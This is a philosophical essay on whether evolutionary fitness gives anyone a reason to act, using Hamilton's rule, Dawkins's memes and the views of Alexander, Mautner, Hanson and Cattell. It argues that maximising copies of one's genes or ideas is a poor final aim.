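# Evolutionary fitness as a reason for action: should an agent aim to spread its genes or its ideas?

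## Genes, memes, fitness and reasons for action

In biology, evolutionary fitness measures how well a type of organism or gene leaves copies of itself compared with its rivals. Whether fitness also gives anyone a reason to act is a question in ethics, and people disagree about the answer. Some hold that creatures shaped by natural selection should aim to spread their genes or their ideas. Others reply that selection is a process that gives no one an obligation, and that an agent's reasons come from elsewhere.

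Suppose a woman with two children can either have a third or spend the same years on a book that may change how strangers live. If her aim is gene-spread (more copies of her own genes in future generations), she should probably have the child. If her aim is meme-spread (more future minds that carry her ideas, values or habits), the book may well be the better choice, though most books find few readers and a child would at least be exposed to her ideas. She may also have reasons unrelated to copying, such as that she would love a third child, or that she thinks the book is true and would help people live better. The dispute is about whether biological aims should override reasons like these, and whether such reasons need any support from biology.

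### Replicators and natural selection

A replicator is anything that gets copied and whose features affect how often it is copied. The standard example is the gene, a stretch of DNA that parents pass to their offspring and that influences how the offspring grow and behave. Copying errors sometimes produce variants, and some variants leave more copies than others. Natural selection requires only this, without foresight or preference at any step. Suppose two variants start out equally common and one leaves one per cent more copies per generation. After a thousand generations, it outnumbers the other by about 21,000 to one.

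Charles Darwin described natural selection in terms of individuals, with the fitter ones leaving more descendants. Dawkins (1995), in *God's Utility Function*, treats this as equivalent to saying that selection favours genes that replicate through many generations. This gene's-eye view, as biologists call it, helps explain traits that harm the animals that have them. Male wrens, for example, sing so much that they attract predators and burn energy they can hardly spare. Dawkins mentions a student of the species who claimed that one of his wild males sang itself to death. Selection can still favour such singing, because a gene that makes males attractive to females passes into the next generation even if it shortens some of their lives.

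Dawkins calls such genes "selfish", which has misled many readers. He uses the word as a metaphor for a pattern in how many copies of each gene are passed on, and says explicitly that genes do not care about anything.

### Inclusive fitness and Hamilton's rule

Some animals help others in ways that reduce their own reproduction. A worker honey bee gathers pollen for her mother's larvae and has no offspring. Biologists call this altruism. Rubin, in *Inclusive Fitness and Kin Selection* (2024), stresses that the term means only that one organism lowers its own fitness and raises another's, and doesn't imply morality or even intention. Altruism is puzzling because a gene that makes its bearers leave fewer offspring should disappear.

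The usual explanation for altruism had been that cooperative groups outlast selfish ones. The biologist W. D. Hamilton distrusted it, because selection between groups is slow while selection within each group happens every generation. In *The Evolution of Altruistic Behavior*, Hamilton (1963) offered a different explanation, using a model he admitted was crude. A gene G inclines its bearer to help others, and a rival gene g does nothing. G spreads if the genes added to the population by this help include a higher proportion of G than the population as a whole. Helping a random neighbour leaves the helper worse off without spreading G, because the neighbour is no more likely than anyone else to carry it. Helping a relative can spread G, because relatives are more likely to carry the same gene.

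How far relatives count depends on relatedness, written r. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. Hamilton's condition was that the relative's gain must exceed the helper's loss by a factor of more than 1/r, so more than twofold for a full sibling and more than fourfold for a half-sibling. Textbooks now write the cost to the helper as c and the benefit to the relative as b, and state Hamilton's rule as

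rb > c.

Suppose an animal dies to save three full siblings, and all four could have expected the same number of offspring. If the cost is 1, the benefit is 3. Relatedness is 0.5, and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, so selection favours a gene for this behaviour. With two siblings, the product is exactly 1 and the gene only breaks even. Rubin retells a joke by the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane, who said he was ready to die if it saved two of his brothers, or else eight of his cousins. The gene would break even in both cases.

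The benefit in this sum is future reproduction only. If the three siblings are past breeding age and help nobody else to breed, b is zero and the rule predicts no rescue. That is unremarkable as a prediction about which genes spread, but monstrous as advice about whom to pull out of a river. Most of the trouble in this subject comes from confusing the prediction with the advice.

Hamilton (1964), in *The Genetical Evolution of Social Behaviour. I*, gave the underlying quantity its name, inclusive fitness: an individual's effect on the reproduction of itself and its relatives, each relative weighted by relatedness. Rubin's account of the bookkeeping is easiest to follow with numbers. An animal has three offspring, one of which it owes to a neighbour's help, and it in turn enables that neighbour to have one more. Its personal fitness is 3. For inclusive fitness, take away the one that the neighbour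 made possible and add the neighbour's extra one multiplied by r, which gives 2 + r, or 2.5 if the neighbour is a full sibling. (Biologists still argue over the exact definition.)

So aiming to spread one's genes is not quite the same as aiming to have children. If the woman with the book to write could instead help her sister raise two children who would not otherwise exist, that would do as much to spread her genes as having a third child of her own.

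Hamilton wrote that each organism should come to behave so that it "appears to be attempting" to maximise its inclusive fitness. A bee doesn't actually attempt this, which would require her to calculate how closely she is related to other bees.

### Memes

Memes, like genes, fit the definition of a replicator. Blackmore (2024), in *Gene and Meme*, traces the word "meme" to Dawkins's 1976 book *The Selfish Gene*. Dawkins wanted a name for a unit of imitation that would rhyme with "gene", so he shortened a Greek word for an imitated thing. His examples included tunes, ideas and catchphrases. Most people now use the word for jokes and pictures on the internet, but here it has its older, wider sense of an idea, habit or norm that passes from person to person by imitation or teaching.

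People copy ideas imperfectly, and, as with genes, some versions spread better than others. Dawkins, in *Memes*, the chapter of *The Selfish Gene* that introduced the term, quotes his colleague N. K. Humphrey, who says that a fertile meme turns a brain into a vehicle for copying itself, as a virus does with a cell. The comparison shows that an idea can spread without benefiting its carriers, and even while lowering their fitness, as when a celibate religious order recruits new members for centuries.

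Ideas also follow family lines less closely than genes do. A child receives half of each parent's genes but may grow up to reject everything the parents believe, while a stranger who shares none of the woman's recent ancestry may adopt her whole outlook from one book. Aiming to spread one's genes can therefore lead to a different life from aiming to spread one's memes, though the two aims overlap wherever parents succeed in teaching their children. Memetics, the attempt to build a science on the idea of the meme, has critics, but the ethical question can be addressed without settling that dispute, since ideas plainly spread and a person can aim to spread hers with or without a theory of the units.

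### What Dawkins meant by a utility function

The best-known statement that life is "for" copying is Dawkins's 1995 article, which uses two borrowed notions, reverse engineering and the utility function. To reverse engineer an unfamiliar device, an engineer assumes that somebody designed it for a purpose, then asks what purpose would explain its parts. Dawkins gives the example of a future archaeologist who digs up a slide rule. It would do for drawing straight lines or buttering bread, but neither use explains the sliding middle piece or the precise logarithmic scales, whereas rapid multiplication does. Dawkins takes "utility function" from economics and defines it as "that which is maximized".

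He then applies both to animals, imagining that a divine engineer made them. A cheetah's teeth, eyes, legs and spine look like parts of a machine for killing gazelles. A gazelle looks like a machine for staying alive and making cheetahs starve. Taken separately, the two animals suggest rival gods, or one god who enjoys blood sports. A single quantity, the survival of DNA, accounts for both animals, because each body has the features that helped the DNA inside it to survive.

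Dawkins supports this by arguing that the living world does not maximise more attractive candidates. If it maximised the welfare of forests, trees would all stay short, getting the same sunlight without having to grow tall trunks. But in a forest of short trees, any variant that grew a little taller would leave more descendants, so the whole forest ends up tall. If it maximised the comfort of animals, a gene that tranquillised gazelles just before the fatal bite would be common. Dawkins sees no reason to expect such a gene, because calming a doomed gazelle does not help pass the gene on. Nor does the living world maximise long life, since selection has favoured vigour in the breeding years and done little to prolong life after them.

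This is a persuasive description of what selection favours, but nothing follows from it about what anyone should want. One of Dawkins's own examples shows why. He points out that one could reverse-engineer a government's behaviour and that, in some countries, it might turn out to maximise the wealth of the ruling family. A citizen who discovered this would learn something about her government, but she would not gain a reason to make the family richer. Similarly, learning that her body has the features that got DNA copied does not give a person a reason to spread her genes.

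The cheetah and the slide rule also differ because somebody made the slide rule for multiplying, so its purpose was once a purpose somebody had. Dawkins uses the divine engineer only to explain his point, and when he drops it at the end no purpose remains, only what he calls "pitiless indifference". The line that *Scientific American* printed under the title, that life has "no higher purpose" than the survival of DNA, suggests that life does have this one low purpose. Dawkins denies in the article that it has any, and he had already written in *The Selfish Gene* that people can rebel against their replicators.

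### Causes, reasons and two kinds of value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) starts from a distinction between normative reasons, which favour an action, and motivating reasons, which are those for which someone acts. An older entry in the same encyclopedia gives the example of Galahad, who sticks pins in the Paraguayan flag because he hates Paraguayans and believes that they are evil. His hatred and belief explain his action without justifying it.

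An evolutionary cause is more remote than either a normative or a motivating reason. Suppose a father gets up at three in the morning because his baby is crying. The normative reason is that the baby is hungry. His motivating reason may be the same, or it may be that he wants to go back to sleep. He finds the cry unbearable partly, presumably, because parents who could ignore it left fewer surviving children. All of these can be true together. He need never think about the evolutionary cause, and learning about it would not give him another reason to warm the milk.

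That is the ordinary view of the case, and someone who believes an agent should aim to spread its genes will want to contest it. They cannot refute it by pointing to the cause alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, by the philosopher William FitzPatrick, separates using evolution to explain moral thought from using it to justify or undermine moral claims, and holds that there is no simple way to get from explanation to justification. Doing so requires a further premise, which will itself be an ethical claim.

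The other distinction is between final and instrumental value. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, say that a thing has final value when it is worth having for its own sake. A thing has instrumental value when it helps to bring about something else, as money does. We can test which kind of value the woman attaches to the spread of her ideas by imagining that the book sold millions of copies but no reader lived any better for it. She values the spread finally if she would still be glad that the copies sold, and instrumentally if she would feel that the whole thing had failed.

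Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, warns against conflating the distinction between ends and means with the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic goodness. On the usual definition, a thing has intrinsic value if its value depends only on its internal properties, and several philosophers argue that a thing can be worth valuing for its own sake without meeting that condition. A wedding ring might be an example, since an identical ring from the same shop would not replace it. Similarly, someone who cares about copies of *her own* genes cares about them because of their relation to her, so it is no refutation to point out that nothing about a particular string of DNA makes it worth caring about. She may still lack good grounds for caring.

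### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The remark that we are "built to reproduce" can mean any of three things.

The explanatory claim is that natural selection explains our values. Nearly everyone accepts some version of it, though how many of our values it explains is an open question. FitzPatrick treats it as uncontroversial that the general human capacity for moral judgment has some evolutionary explanation, but adds that the content of particular judgments might still come from reasoning, roughly as our beliefs in physics seem to. It seems plausible that selection directly shaped a tendency to favour one's family, and less plausible that it directly shaped a belief in duties to distant strangers. Biologists and psychologists can study these questions without taking any view about how people should live.

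The final-value claim is that we should value replication for its own sake. Evidence from fossils or genomes cannot establish this, because it is a claim about what is worth wanting. It also does not depend on the explanatory claim, since a person could think replication is worth pursuing for its own sake while believing that selection had almost no influence on human values.

The instrumental claim is that we should try to spread our genes or ideas as a means to what we already value. Someone who cares about animal suffering may want more people in the next century to care about it too, and may raise children or write books to bring that about. Whether she is right to do so depends partly on facts, such as whether children keep their parents' convictions and whether readers act on what they read.

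The final-value and instrumental claims can support the same behaviour for a long time before they diverge. Suppose the publisher tells our author that the book would sell ten times as well if she reversed its conclusion. She has a reason to consider this if she values having her work copied for its own sake, but not if she wants her ideas to spread because she thinks they would do good, since the extra copies would spread a conclusion she doesn't hold.

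Writers on this question mostly agree on the explanatory claim. They disagree about whether anyone should value replication for its own sake, and about how far it serves the things people already value.

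## The case for spreading one's genes

Few published writers tell people to maximise the copies of their genes. The idea comes up more often on internet forums, where people who have just discovered evolutionary theory wonder whether it should change how they live. The academics who come closest to endorsing it either deny that anyone is obliged to act on it or recommend a different aim. The biologist Richard D. Alexander argued that human interests are reproductive but denied that anyone is obliged to serve them. The chemist Michael Mautner wants people to propagate life in general. Anyone making the full case for spreading one's genes therefore has to take some premises from writers who reject the conclusion.

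### What organisms are for

One argument starts from the thought that living things have a purpose.

1. If a thing is for something, it does well by doing that.
2. Organisms are for reproducing, since their bodies and behaviour serve that outcome.
3. Human beings are organisms.
4. So a human being does well by reproducing, and has a reason to do it.

Dawkins's cheetah and gazelle give some support to the second premise, although he denies that any purpose lies behind them. Mautner, in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space* (2009), argues that organisms do have a purpose. He relies on a principle he calls observational equivalence, which holds that two phenomena are identical if we can observe no difference between them. Physicists treat gravity and acceleration this way, because a person in a closed lift can't tell which of the two is pressing her to the floor. Mautner says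 organisms act as if they were pursuing survival and propagation. He concludes that this is in effect their purpose, whether or not they plan anything, and that humans share it because they are alive.

The principle requires a match in *all* observables, though, and human behaviour doesn't match. A man who was pursuing copies of his genes would donate to every sperm bank that would take him, but most men never donate to one. Mautner's defender might answer that organisms have the aim but make mistakes, as moths do when they fly to their deaths around electric lights. That may explain the moths' behaviour, but a woman on the pill knows that it prevents pregnancy and usually takes it for that reason.

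The first premise is also open to doubt, since a function produced by natural selection may not give its bearer a reason to do anything. Mautner himself grants that all ethics are subjective and claims only that science can give them a rational foundation.

### Real interests

Alexander's work suggests a different argument, based on what is good for a person rather than on her purpose. In *Evolution, Social Behavior, and Ethics* (1981), he complained that the many social theorists who had explained human behaviour by self-interest either never said what that interest was or took it to be happiness or survival. He identified it as reproductive success or, in a fast-changing modern environment, whatever now stands in for it. On his view, pleasures exist because pursuing them led to reproduction in past environments.

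There are good reasons to rule out survival as the function of a lifetime. Alexander (1987), in *The Biology of Moral Systems*, points out that people regularly risk their lives for status, resources and mates. Most species live for less than a year, but if selection had maximised lifespan, there would be many more organisms like redwoods and bristlecone pines. Some adult butterflies have lost their mouthparts, so they can't eat and spend their short adult lives finding mates and laying eggs. This makes sense if lifetimes evolved to get genes into the next generation rather than to keep the organism alive.

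A defender of gene-spread can build on this.

1. People can have interests they do not know about.
2. An organism's interests are whatever its lifetime evolved to accomplish.
3. Lifetimes evolved to get genes into later generations, through offspring and other relatives.
4. A rational person pursues her real interests once she learns what they are.
5. So a rational person who learns all this will aim to spread her genes.

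Alexander accepts the first three premises. He notes that biologists study the interests of animals without supposing that the animals know them. Nobody had heard of genes before the twentieth century, so humans could not have evolved to want copies of them as such. He even expects people to reject the goal when they consider it consciously, because he thinks selection favoured some self-deception. He proposes testing the theory, which might otherwise seem impossible to refute, by seeing whether people who have never heard of it behave as it predicts. He suggests, for instance, that parents punish a child more for cheating relatives or useful friends, or for cheating clumsily, than for cheating itself.

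He does not accept the fourth premise in the sense the argument needs. In his 1981 essay he writes that each person "should" treat others so as to maximise inclusive fitness, but he puts "should" in quotation marks and offers the sentence as a description of the ethics of the past. He later says that evolutionary understanding has little to contribute to the choice of moral goals. In his 1987 book he denies more bluntly that having evolved to serve our genes means we are "obliged to serve them". The only "ought" he draws from biology there is conditional: we ought to study evolution if we want to be masters of our own fates and conscious effort is the best way to achieve that.

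I think he was right to stop there, because "interest" changes its meaning between the second premise and the fourth.

In the second premise, "interest" is a biologist's term for an evolved tendency, and in the fourth it means what is good for someone. People can have interests they don't know about. A smoker in 1900 had an interest in quitting, though nobody had told him so, because quitting would protect things he already cared about, such as breathing. But suppose a woman of eighty is in pain and has no living relatives. Nothing anyone does for her will pass a gene to the next generation, so the second premise implies that she has no interest in morphine. A defender can reply that she does, because avoiding pain is an evolved tendency too. But then her interests include everything she evolved to want, and copying genes has no special place among them.

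### What lasts after death

The third argument is more personal. In *Becoming a gene machine*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, a reader of *The Selfish Gene* who goes by Delta describes coming to terms with the thought that genes "are the only part of me that will outlive me". This thought could be made into an argument for spreading one's genes as follows.

1. People have reason to want something of themselves to last.
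2. A person's genes are the only part of her that lasts.
3. So she has reason to make sure that her genes last.

The first premise describes a common wish, which people who endow libraries seem to share. Several replies to Delta attack the second premise. One commenter points out that a person's atoms will outlast her, as will her books, her photographs and other people's memories of her. These examples leave the weaker claim that genes are one of the things that last. Some arithmetic shows how much of her they preserve.

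A child receives half of each parent's genome, so a descendant *n* generations later carries an expected 1/2ⁿ of it. If everyone in the line has *k* children, that generation contains kⁿ descendants, and together they carry

kⁿ × 1/2ⁿ = (k/2)ⁿ

genomes' worth of the ancestor's DNA. With two children each, ten generations produce 1,024 descendants with an expected 1/1,024 of her genome apiece, which adds up to one genome. With three children each, they produce 59,049 descendants and about 58 genomes' worth. (These are averages. DNA passes down in long blocks, so some of these descendants will have inherited none of hers.)

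Having a third child contributes little by itself to the jump from 1 to 58, because nearly all of that increase depends on how many children her descendants have. If she has three children and everyone after her has two, the tenth generation contains 1,536 descendants, who together carry 1.5 genomes' worth of her genes. To reach 58, nearly 30,000 of her descendants would each have to have three children as well, over roughly three centuries.

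The head counts are also correct only if her descendants never have children with each other. That can't hold for long, since at three children each the twenty-first generation would number more than ten billion people. When two of her descendants have a child together, the formula counts that child twice, so it overstates the number of distinct descendants. The total amount of her DNA is unaffected, because the child inherits some from both parents.

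Most of the genes these descendants carry would exist without her. Mautner says any two humans share over 99 per cent of their genome, and most of the variants in the remainder are also common among strangers. (Helping a stranger still doesn't spread her genes, for the reason Hamilton gave.) She is distinctive mainly for her combination of variants, and reproduction breaks that up. Her child inherits half of it, and her grandchild about a quarter.

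So nearly all of her DNA sequences will survive whether or not she has children, and having children won't preserve her particular combination of them. She might instead want to have descendants in three hundred years, and nothing in the arithmetic makes that foolish. But then she cares about ancestry rather than the number of copies.

### Asking whether to adopt the aim

Delta offers four guesses about how someone would change if they fully absorbed the idea of being a gene machine. They would rethink their attitude to animals and other possible minds, perhaps with more empathy. They would be more aware of death, which could lead them to take better care of themselves and others, or to value life less because it is short. They would feel closer to other humans, and might take up long projects for humanity's benefit. Less admirably, they might look down on people who still believed they were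 special.

None of these is the spreading of one's genes. One commenter remarked that, apart from the last, they sounded like things Delta already believed. The same commenter had drawn a simpler conclusion: "Hm, shit, I'd better have kids." This was because of an argument, credited to the economist Robin Hanson, that over the very long term childlessness by choice weeds out whatever genes permit the choice. The commenter feared that this might leave people in the far future with fewer choices. Another reader was puzzled by the idea that people who don't want children should have them so that later generations can still choose not to. The first commenter explained that the worry was about choice in general, since a change in the brain that removed one option would probably remove others. This is an instrumental case for reproduction, in which having children is a means of protecting human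 freedom. The commenter also said they had come to want children since deciding to have them.

Someone else drew the most direct conclusion from the aim, which is to reproduce as much as possible, and recommended sperm donation as a "quick hack" that avoids a couple of decades of child-rearing. By the arithmetic above this is sound advice, since ten children by donation pass on five genomes' worth and raising three children passes on one and a half. Yet when a reader asked the commenter who had resolved to have kids whether that meant starting a family or donating sperm, the commenter said donation was less likely, though someone who wanted only to copy their genes would have no reason to prefer a family.

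In another thread, *What's the goal in life*, a poster had a different motive. They wanted a single goal that could settle questions such as how to divide time between work and family, and suggested that inclusive genetic fitness might be "a reasonable terminal goal", meaning a final value. The idea is attractive because one quantity would rank every option. Someone replied that it was a bad idea and that evolution is not your friend. A definite answer to every question is worth little if the answers are bad, and a rule to maximise one's height would be just as definite.

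### Spreading life in general

Mautner's own proposal gives no special weight to one's own genes. His biotic ethics values the process common to all cellular life, in which DNA codes for proteins and proteins help to copy DNA. His panbiotic ethics adds the aim of having as much of this life as possible, throughout the universe and for as long as possible. On this view, it is good to secure life and evil to threaten it. Mautner argues in *Seeding the Universe with Life* that because we belong to life and share its drive to propagate, we should propagate life as a whole.

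He proposes to measure success by adding up living mass over time, in kilogram-years. If B(t) is the total biomass at time t, the quantity to maximise is

∫ B(t) dt

over the habitable lifetime of the universe. He estimates that the carbon-rich asteroids could support 6 × 10²⁰ kilograms of biomass, which over the Sun's remaining five billion years comes to 3 × 10³⁰ kilogram-years. People could also begin sending capsules of microorganisms to young solar systems, using solar sails, in the hope that some would eventually evolve into intelligent beings.

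This aim is very different from spreading one's own genes, which would give someone a reason to value her own third child but not a stranger's. On Mautner's measure the two children count equally, and a capsule of bacteria that takes hold around another star could count for vastly more than either. He would accept heavily altered humans, such as people with organs for photosynthesis, as long as they still reproduced through genes and proteins, but he would reject replacing them with robots because that would end biological life.

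Mautner's impartiality makes his view more attractive as an ethics, because nobody has to rank her own DNA above her neighbour's. But measuring value by the amount of life has the awkward consequence that a tonne of bacteria counts as much as a tonne of people, however the people's lives are going. Mautner adds that the quality of future life matters and that we may wish to maximise conscious life. These additions are sensible, but they don't come from the drive to propagate, which bacteria fully share. Once he allows that conscious life is better, he is judging life by more than its quantity.

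### Harm to others

The most serious objection to aiming to spread one's genes is that this aim would license terrible acts. A man may spread his genes further by committing rape, deceiving a woman about his intentions, or deceiving another man into raising his child. If all that matters is the number of copies of his genes, the victims' suffering counts against these acts only to the extent that it reduces that number.

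Another problem is that aiming to spread one's genes can give an agent a reason to harm rivals. Alexander notes that natural selection depends on how common a gene becomes relative to its alternatives, not on its absolute numbers. Suppose ten couples have two children each. One couple can raise its share of the next generation from a tenth to a seventh by having a third child, which makes 3 out of 21. It can reach the same share by preventing six of the other couples' eighteen births, which makes 2 out of 14. A defender of the aim can avoid this by counting copies rather than share. Harming rivals would then help only when it freed up land, food or mates, though historically it often has.

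The psychologist Raymond Cattell went some way towards basing morality on evolutionary success, though of groups rather than individuals. In *Beyondism*, he starts from the premise that evolution is the fundamental process in the universe and looks for the ethical rules a group needs to adapt and survive. Religion of Beyondism (2022), an admirer's website that presents the system as a eugenic religion, reproduces passages of his writing. Cattell holds that the right rules of conduct within a group are those that best secure its viability, and that charity between individuals is a major one. He considers competition the primary law between groups. He also asks groups to show each other goodwill and fair play, but he condemns outright transfers between them as a "pernicious and evil interruption of group evolution", because he thinks they reward groups whose habits and genes have not earned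 it.

Taken literally, this would condemn a rich country for giving grain to a starving one. Cattell considered charity between groups and ruled it out, because his standard gives the hungry no claim of their own. The text on Religion of Beyondism adds that, in the last resort, only the survival of groups settles which changes were progress. By that test, a people who had wiped out their neighbours and flourished would have a strong claim to have progressed. Cattell's boundary conditions on competition might forbid the massacre, but he justifies them as helping to make competition most effective. Beyondism is concerned with the survival of groups rather than the spread of genes, but it shows what happens to the losers when survival becomes the standard of right conduct.

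Defenders of spreading one's genes reply that such acts are bad strategy. *What's the goal in life* observes that maximising inclusive fitness in the short term would look very different from maximising it in the long term. A rapist may go to prison and have no more children, and his relatives may suffer for what he did. Someone who looks a million years ahead has to worry about asteroids and plagues, which no family can deal with alone. She should want science, stable institutions and settlements beyond Earth, and so she should want people to cooperate. Mautner says much the same about his own aim. He argues that expanding into space will take large-scale collaboration, which requires justice, peace, compassion and truth.

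Cooperation does help people and their descendants survive, so a believer in gene-spread who thought carefully would behave decently most of the time, but not always. Alexander's account of the past ethics of inclusive fitness lists what a person would consider before acting: the effects on her relatives' reproduction, how those affected will later treat her and her relatives, and how onlookers will respond. Nothing on this list covers harm to an unrelated victim who cannot retaliate when there are no witnesses.

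A fertility doctor who secretly uses his own sperm in place of the donors' might father fifty children at no expense and be confident that nobody will ever find out. The long-run reply gives him no reason to stop, because his deception won't delay the settlement of space, and fifty extra children put his genes in a better position to benefit from it. A defender could say that he might be caught, or that a society full of such doctors would collapse. But both answers leave out the women he deceived. The first also depends on his odds of being caught, and the second is about what everyone does, when he is deciding only what he will do.

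The reply also supports less cooperation than it seems to. Alexander (2014), in *Predicting The Future*, describes humans as uniquely disposed to combine intense cooperation within groups with intense competition between them, and asks whether affection within groups helps to keep the wars going. Alexander, in *A Biological Interpretation of Moral Systems*, suggests that morality may have arisen to unite one group against others. If he is right, cooperation has often been useful because it made a group better at defeating its neighbours. Someone who aims to spread their genes would then have reason to cooperate with allies and with anyone too strong to attack, but little reason to spare the weak.

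Like this view, utilitarianism holds that decent behavior such as honesty is right because of its results. But utilitarians count the results for everyone, so the deceived women's distress weighs against the doctor's act whether or not anyone discovers it. If the aim is to spread one's genes, their distress matters only if it affects how far the doctor's genes spread.

A more modest believer could try to spread her genes within ordinary moral limits, as a decent businessman pursues profit without committing fraud. If she deceives and injures nobody, the objection from harm doesn't apply to her, and she does no wrong by wanting many descendants. But her limits come from outside that aim and override it when the two conflict, so she already accepts that some things matter more than spreading her genes.

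## The case for spreading one's ideas

People who want something of themselves to last may do better with ideas than with genes. Dawkins (1976) writes in *The Selfish Gene* that we can leave both genes and memes behind when we die, but that memes can last longer. The share of our genes that a descendant carries halves with each generation. Dawkins thinks Elizabeth II quite probably carried none of William the Conqueror's genes, although she was his direct descendant. But a poem, a tune or an invention "may live on, intact". Dawkins adds that the ideas of Socrates, Copernicus and Marconi are still influential, whether or not any of Socrates' genes survive today.

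Dawkins says that we should not seek immortality in reproduction, but he doesn't quite advise us to spread our ideas instead. He ends his chapter on memes by urging readers to defy their genes and, where necessary, their memes. In a 1989 note he calls his designs on human culture "modest almost to vanishing point", since he had introduced memes mainly to show that DNA need not be the only replicator. Anyone who thinks we should aim to spread our memes has to make that argument themselves, drawing on what he wrote.

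### Do ideas last better than genes?

Each descendant's share of a person's genes halves with every generation, though the total passed on stays the same if everyone has two children. The advantage of ideas is that they can be passed on whole. A pupil who learns Pythagoras's theorem gets all of it, and a devoted reader can even adopt most of a writer's system of thought.

The advantage of spreading ideas over genes depends on how much people lose in each retelling. If each person passes on 90 per cent of what she heard, the tenth person still has 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, of the idea, while a tenth-generation descendant has about 0.1 per cent of the genome. If each person passes on only half, the idea is lost as fast as the genome. Writing helps by shortening the chain, because someone who reads Plato today is separated from him by a translation or two rather than a hundred retellings.

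Socrates is an odd example, though, because he wrote nothing, and scholars still argue about how many of the ideas Plato attributes to him were Plato's own. He was also exceptionally successful, whereas most people's ideas are forgotten within a few generations. A woman with three children may well be more likely to have living descendants in 300 years than to have any of her ideas survive.

Another difficulty is that the world would have had radio without Marconi, because other people were working on it. Most of the ideas a woman passes on would likewise exist without her, as would most of her genes. For example, the theorems a mathematics teacher spends her life spreading would survive without her.

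### Is a person her ideas?

Suppose an author has an identical twin who shares her DNA but grew up in a sect whose teachings the author finds repellent. The author also has a former student who is unrelated to her but shares her convictions and her way of arguing. Many people would say that the student carries on more of her than the twin does. If they are right, and she wants to last, she should put her effort into students rather than descendants.

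The example shows that DNA isn't enough to carry on a person, but not that ideas are enough. Much of what makes her who she is will never pass to anybody, such as her memories, her attachments to particular people and the way her hands move at the piano after thirty years of practice. Her genes might even pass on some of her temperament to a grandchild, which no book could do. She doesn't survive just because a thousand readers share her convictions, though something she valued does, and that may be all she hoped for.

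Another argument, which does not depend on what a person is, starts from Dawkins's claim that genes are special because they are replicators. He adds that once brains can imitate, memes begin to evolve in their own right, in ways that need not serve the genes. So anyone who thinks spreading genes is worthwhile *because* they are replicators should think the same of spreading memes. That seems right, but someone who sees no point in spreading genes can agree that the two are on a par and conclude that spreading ideas has no point either.

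The parity between genes and ideas also extends to other things that get copied, such as influenza viruses and chain letters, yet nobody with flu has a reason to infect other people. A defender will say that the virus isn't *hers*. But then the fact that something gets copied isn't enough to give her a reason to spread it, and she needs to explain which of the replicators she carries belong to her.

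### Which origins to side with

Hanson (2023) offers an answer in *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, starting from the problem of how to apply our values to worlds very unlike our own, such as the distant future. Our values come from our culture, genes and experience, and they serve well enough in the situations we usually meet, but they give us little guidance about such worlds. To extend them that far, a person has to find a pattern in her past choices and intuitions, as a scientist fits a curve to scattered measurements, and treat the points that don't fit as errors. Knowing what caused her values may help, but she still has to decide which of these causes to embrace and which to reject as noise.

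Hanson describes two extremes. An agent could embrace every influence on her, down to the accidents that tipped a particular decision. Or she could see herself as primarily the product of natural selection, of both genes and memes, and take success in that selection as her core value. Anything about her that won't help her descendants to be selected in the long run would then be a mistake to correct. Hanson can find no satisfactory principle for stopping between these extremes, and he finds it hard to accept embracing every accident, so he leans towards the second. He grants that this might feel awkward and asks what other principled options there are.

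One reply is that an intermediate position doesn't need a principle. No principle determines how much salt a soup needs, but it doesn't follow that the soup should have either none or as much as possible. A man who realises that he distrusts his neighbour only because the neighbour looks like a boy who once bullied him can drop the distrust and keep his love of music, without a theory that covers both. Winning also fits people's behaviour poorly, since they use contraception, send money to strangers and spend evenings on jigsaw puzzles. A simple theory that fails to fit most of the evidence isn't obviously better than a complicated one that fits it.

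A reader of the essay asked Hanson to choose between two futures. In one, his descendants are mouse-like rodents with no intelligence, and aliens who are fond of them have spread them across the galaxy. In the other, his descendants are intelligent but far fewer, and the aliens confine them to Earth. The rodents are far more successful in evolutionary terms, but the reader expects Hanson to prefer the intelligent descendants, which would mean that he cares about what gets copied as well as how much.

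Someone who favours spreading ideas can reasonably reply that the rodents carry his genes but none of his ideas. But it is easy to construct a similar case for ideas. If he would rather have a few thousand people understand and use everything he wrote than have billions chant one of his sentences without understanding it, he isn't maximising copies of his ideas either.

The blogger Peter McCluskey moves some way towards Hanson's view. In *Disentangling Our Terminal and Instrumental Values* (2023), he cares how much of his "genes", which he uses to include culture, will live on in our successors, including AI systems. He thinks a successor can be one's descendant to a degree, rather than wholly or not at all. He also suspects that people overstate how many of their values are final. For instance, the wish to preserve one's identity and values intact may have begun as a means to power or reproduction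 and later become an end in itself. To the extent that his own wishes about descendants are like that, he would rather relax them and accept heirs who resemble him less, partly because less demanding wishes are easier to satisfy.

Thinking in degrees is an improvement, since nobody passes on their whole outlook. The case for relaxing is weaker. A composer who wants orchestras to play her symphonies won't be content with a ringtone just because it would reach more people. Relaxing a wish makes sense only if the wish is a means to something else, and a wish that began as a means can become an end. McCluskey himself makes this point about sex, which evolved because it spread genes but which people often want for its own sake. He admits he isn't sure which of his own wishes about descendants are means and which are ends.

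### Ideas that harm the people who hold them

Dawkins gives hell fire as an example of a meme that spreads while harming the people who carry it. The threat of torment after death has caused great anguish, and it has kept people observing the religion that teaches it. He doubts that priests were clever enough to have planned this, and thinks the idea probably lasted because it was so frightening. Blind faith lasts because people who think it wrong to ask for evidence are unlikely to come across any against their beliefs. In extreme cases people die for an idea, and Dawkins uses Keith Henson's word "memeoids" for those whose own survival no longer matters to them.

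Blackmore points out that benefiting people is only one of many ways memes survive, so an idea can succeed without benefiting the person who holds it. A woman who spent her childhood terrified of hell and now terrifies her own children has passed the idea on successfully, but it's hard to see what she has gained.

The natural reply is that people often suffer for ideas and are right to. A dissident imprisoned for writing a pamphlet may think it was well worth it, and calling her the pamphlet's victim would be insulting. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks harm to the carrier settles the matter. But the dissident differs from the frightened mother in having thought about her idea, knowing what may happen to her and still standing by it, not in how many copies she made. A defender of spreading ideas who now says we should spread only those we would endorse on reflection has a much more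 attractive aim, but under that aim replication no longer decides what is worth spreading.

### What counts as a copy

Someone who aims to spread her ideas needs to know when she has succeeded, but ideas change as people pass them on. Dawkins admits to being on "shaky ground" here. He says he took ideas from the biologist Robert Trivers, changed their emphasis and mixed them with his own and other people's before he passed them on. This looks more like blending than the copying of a gene.

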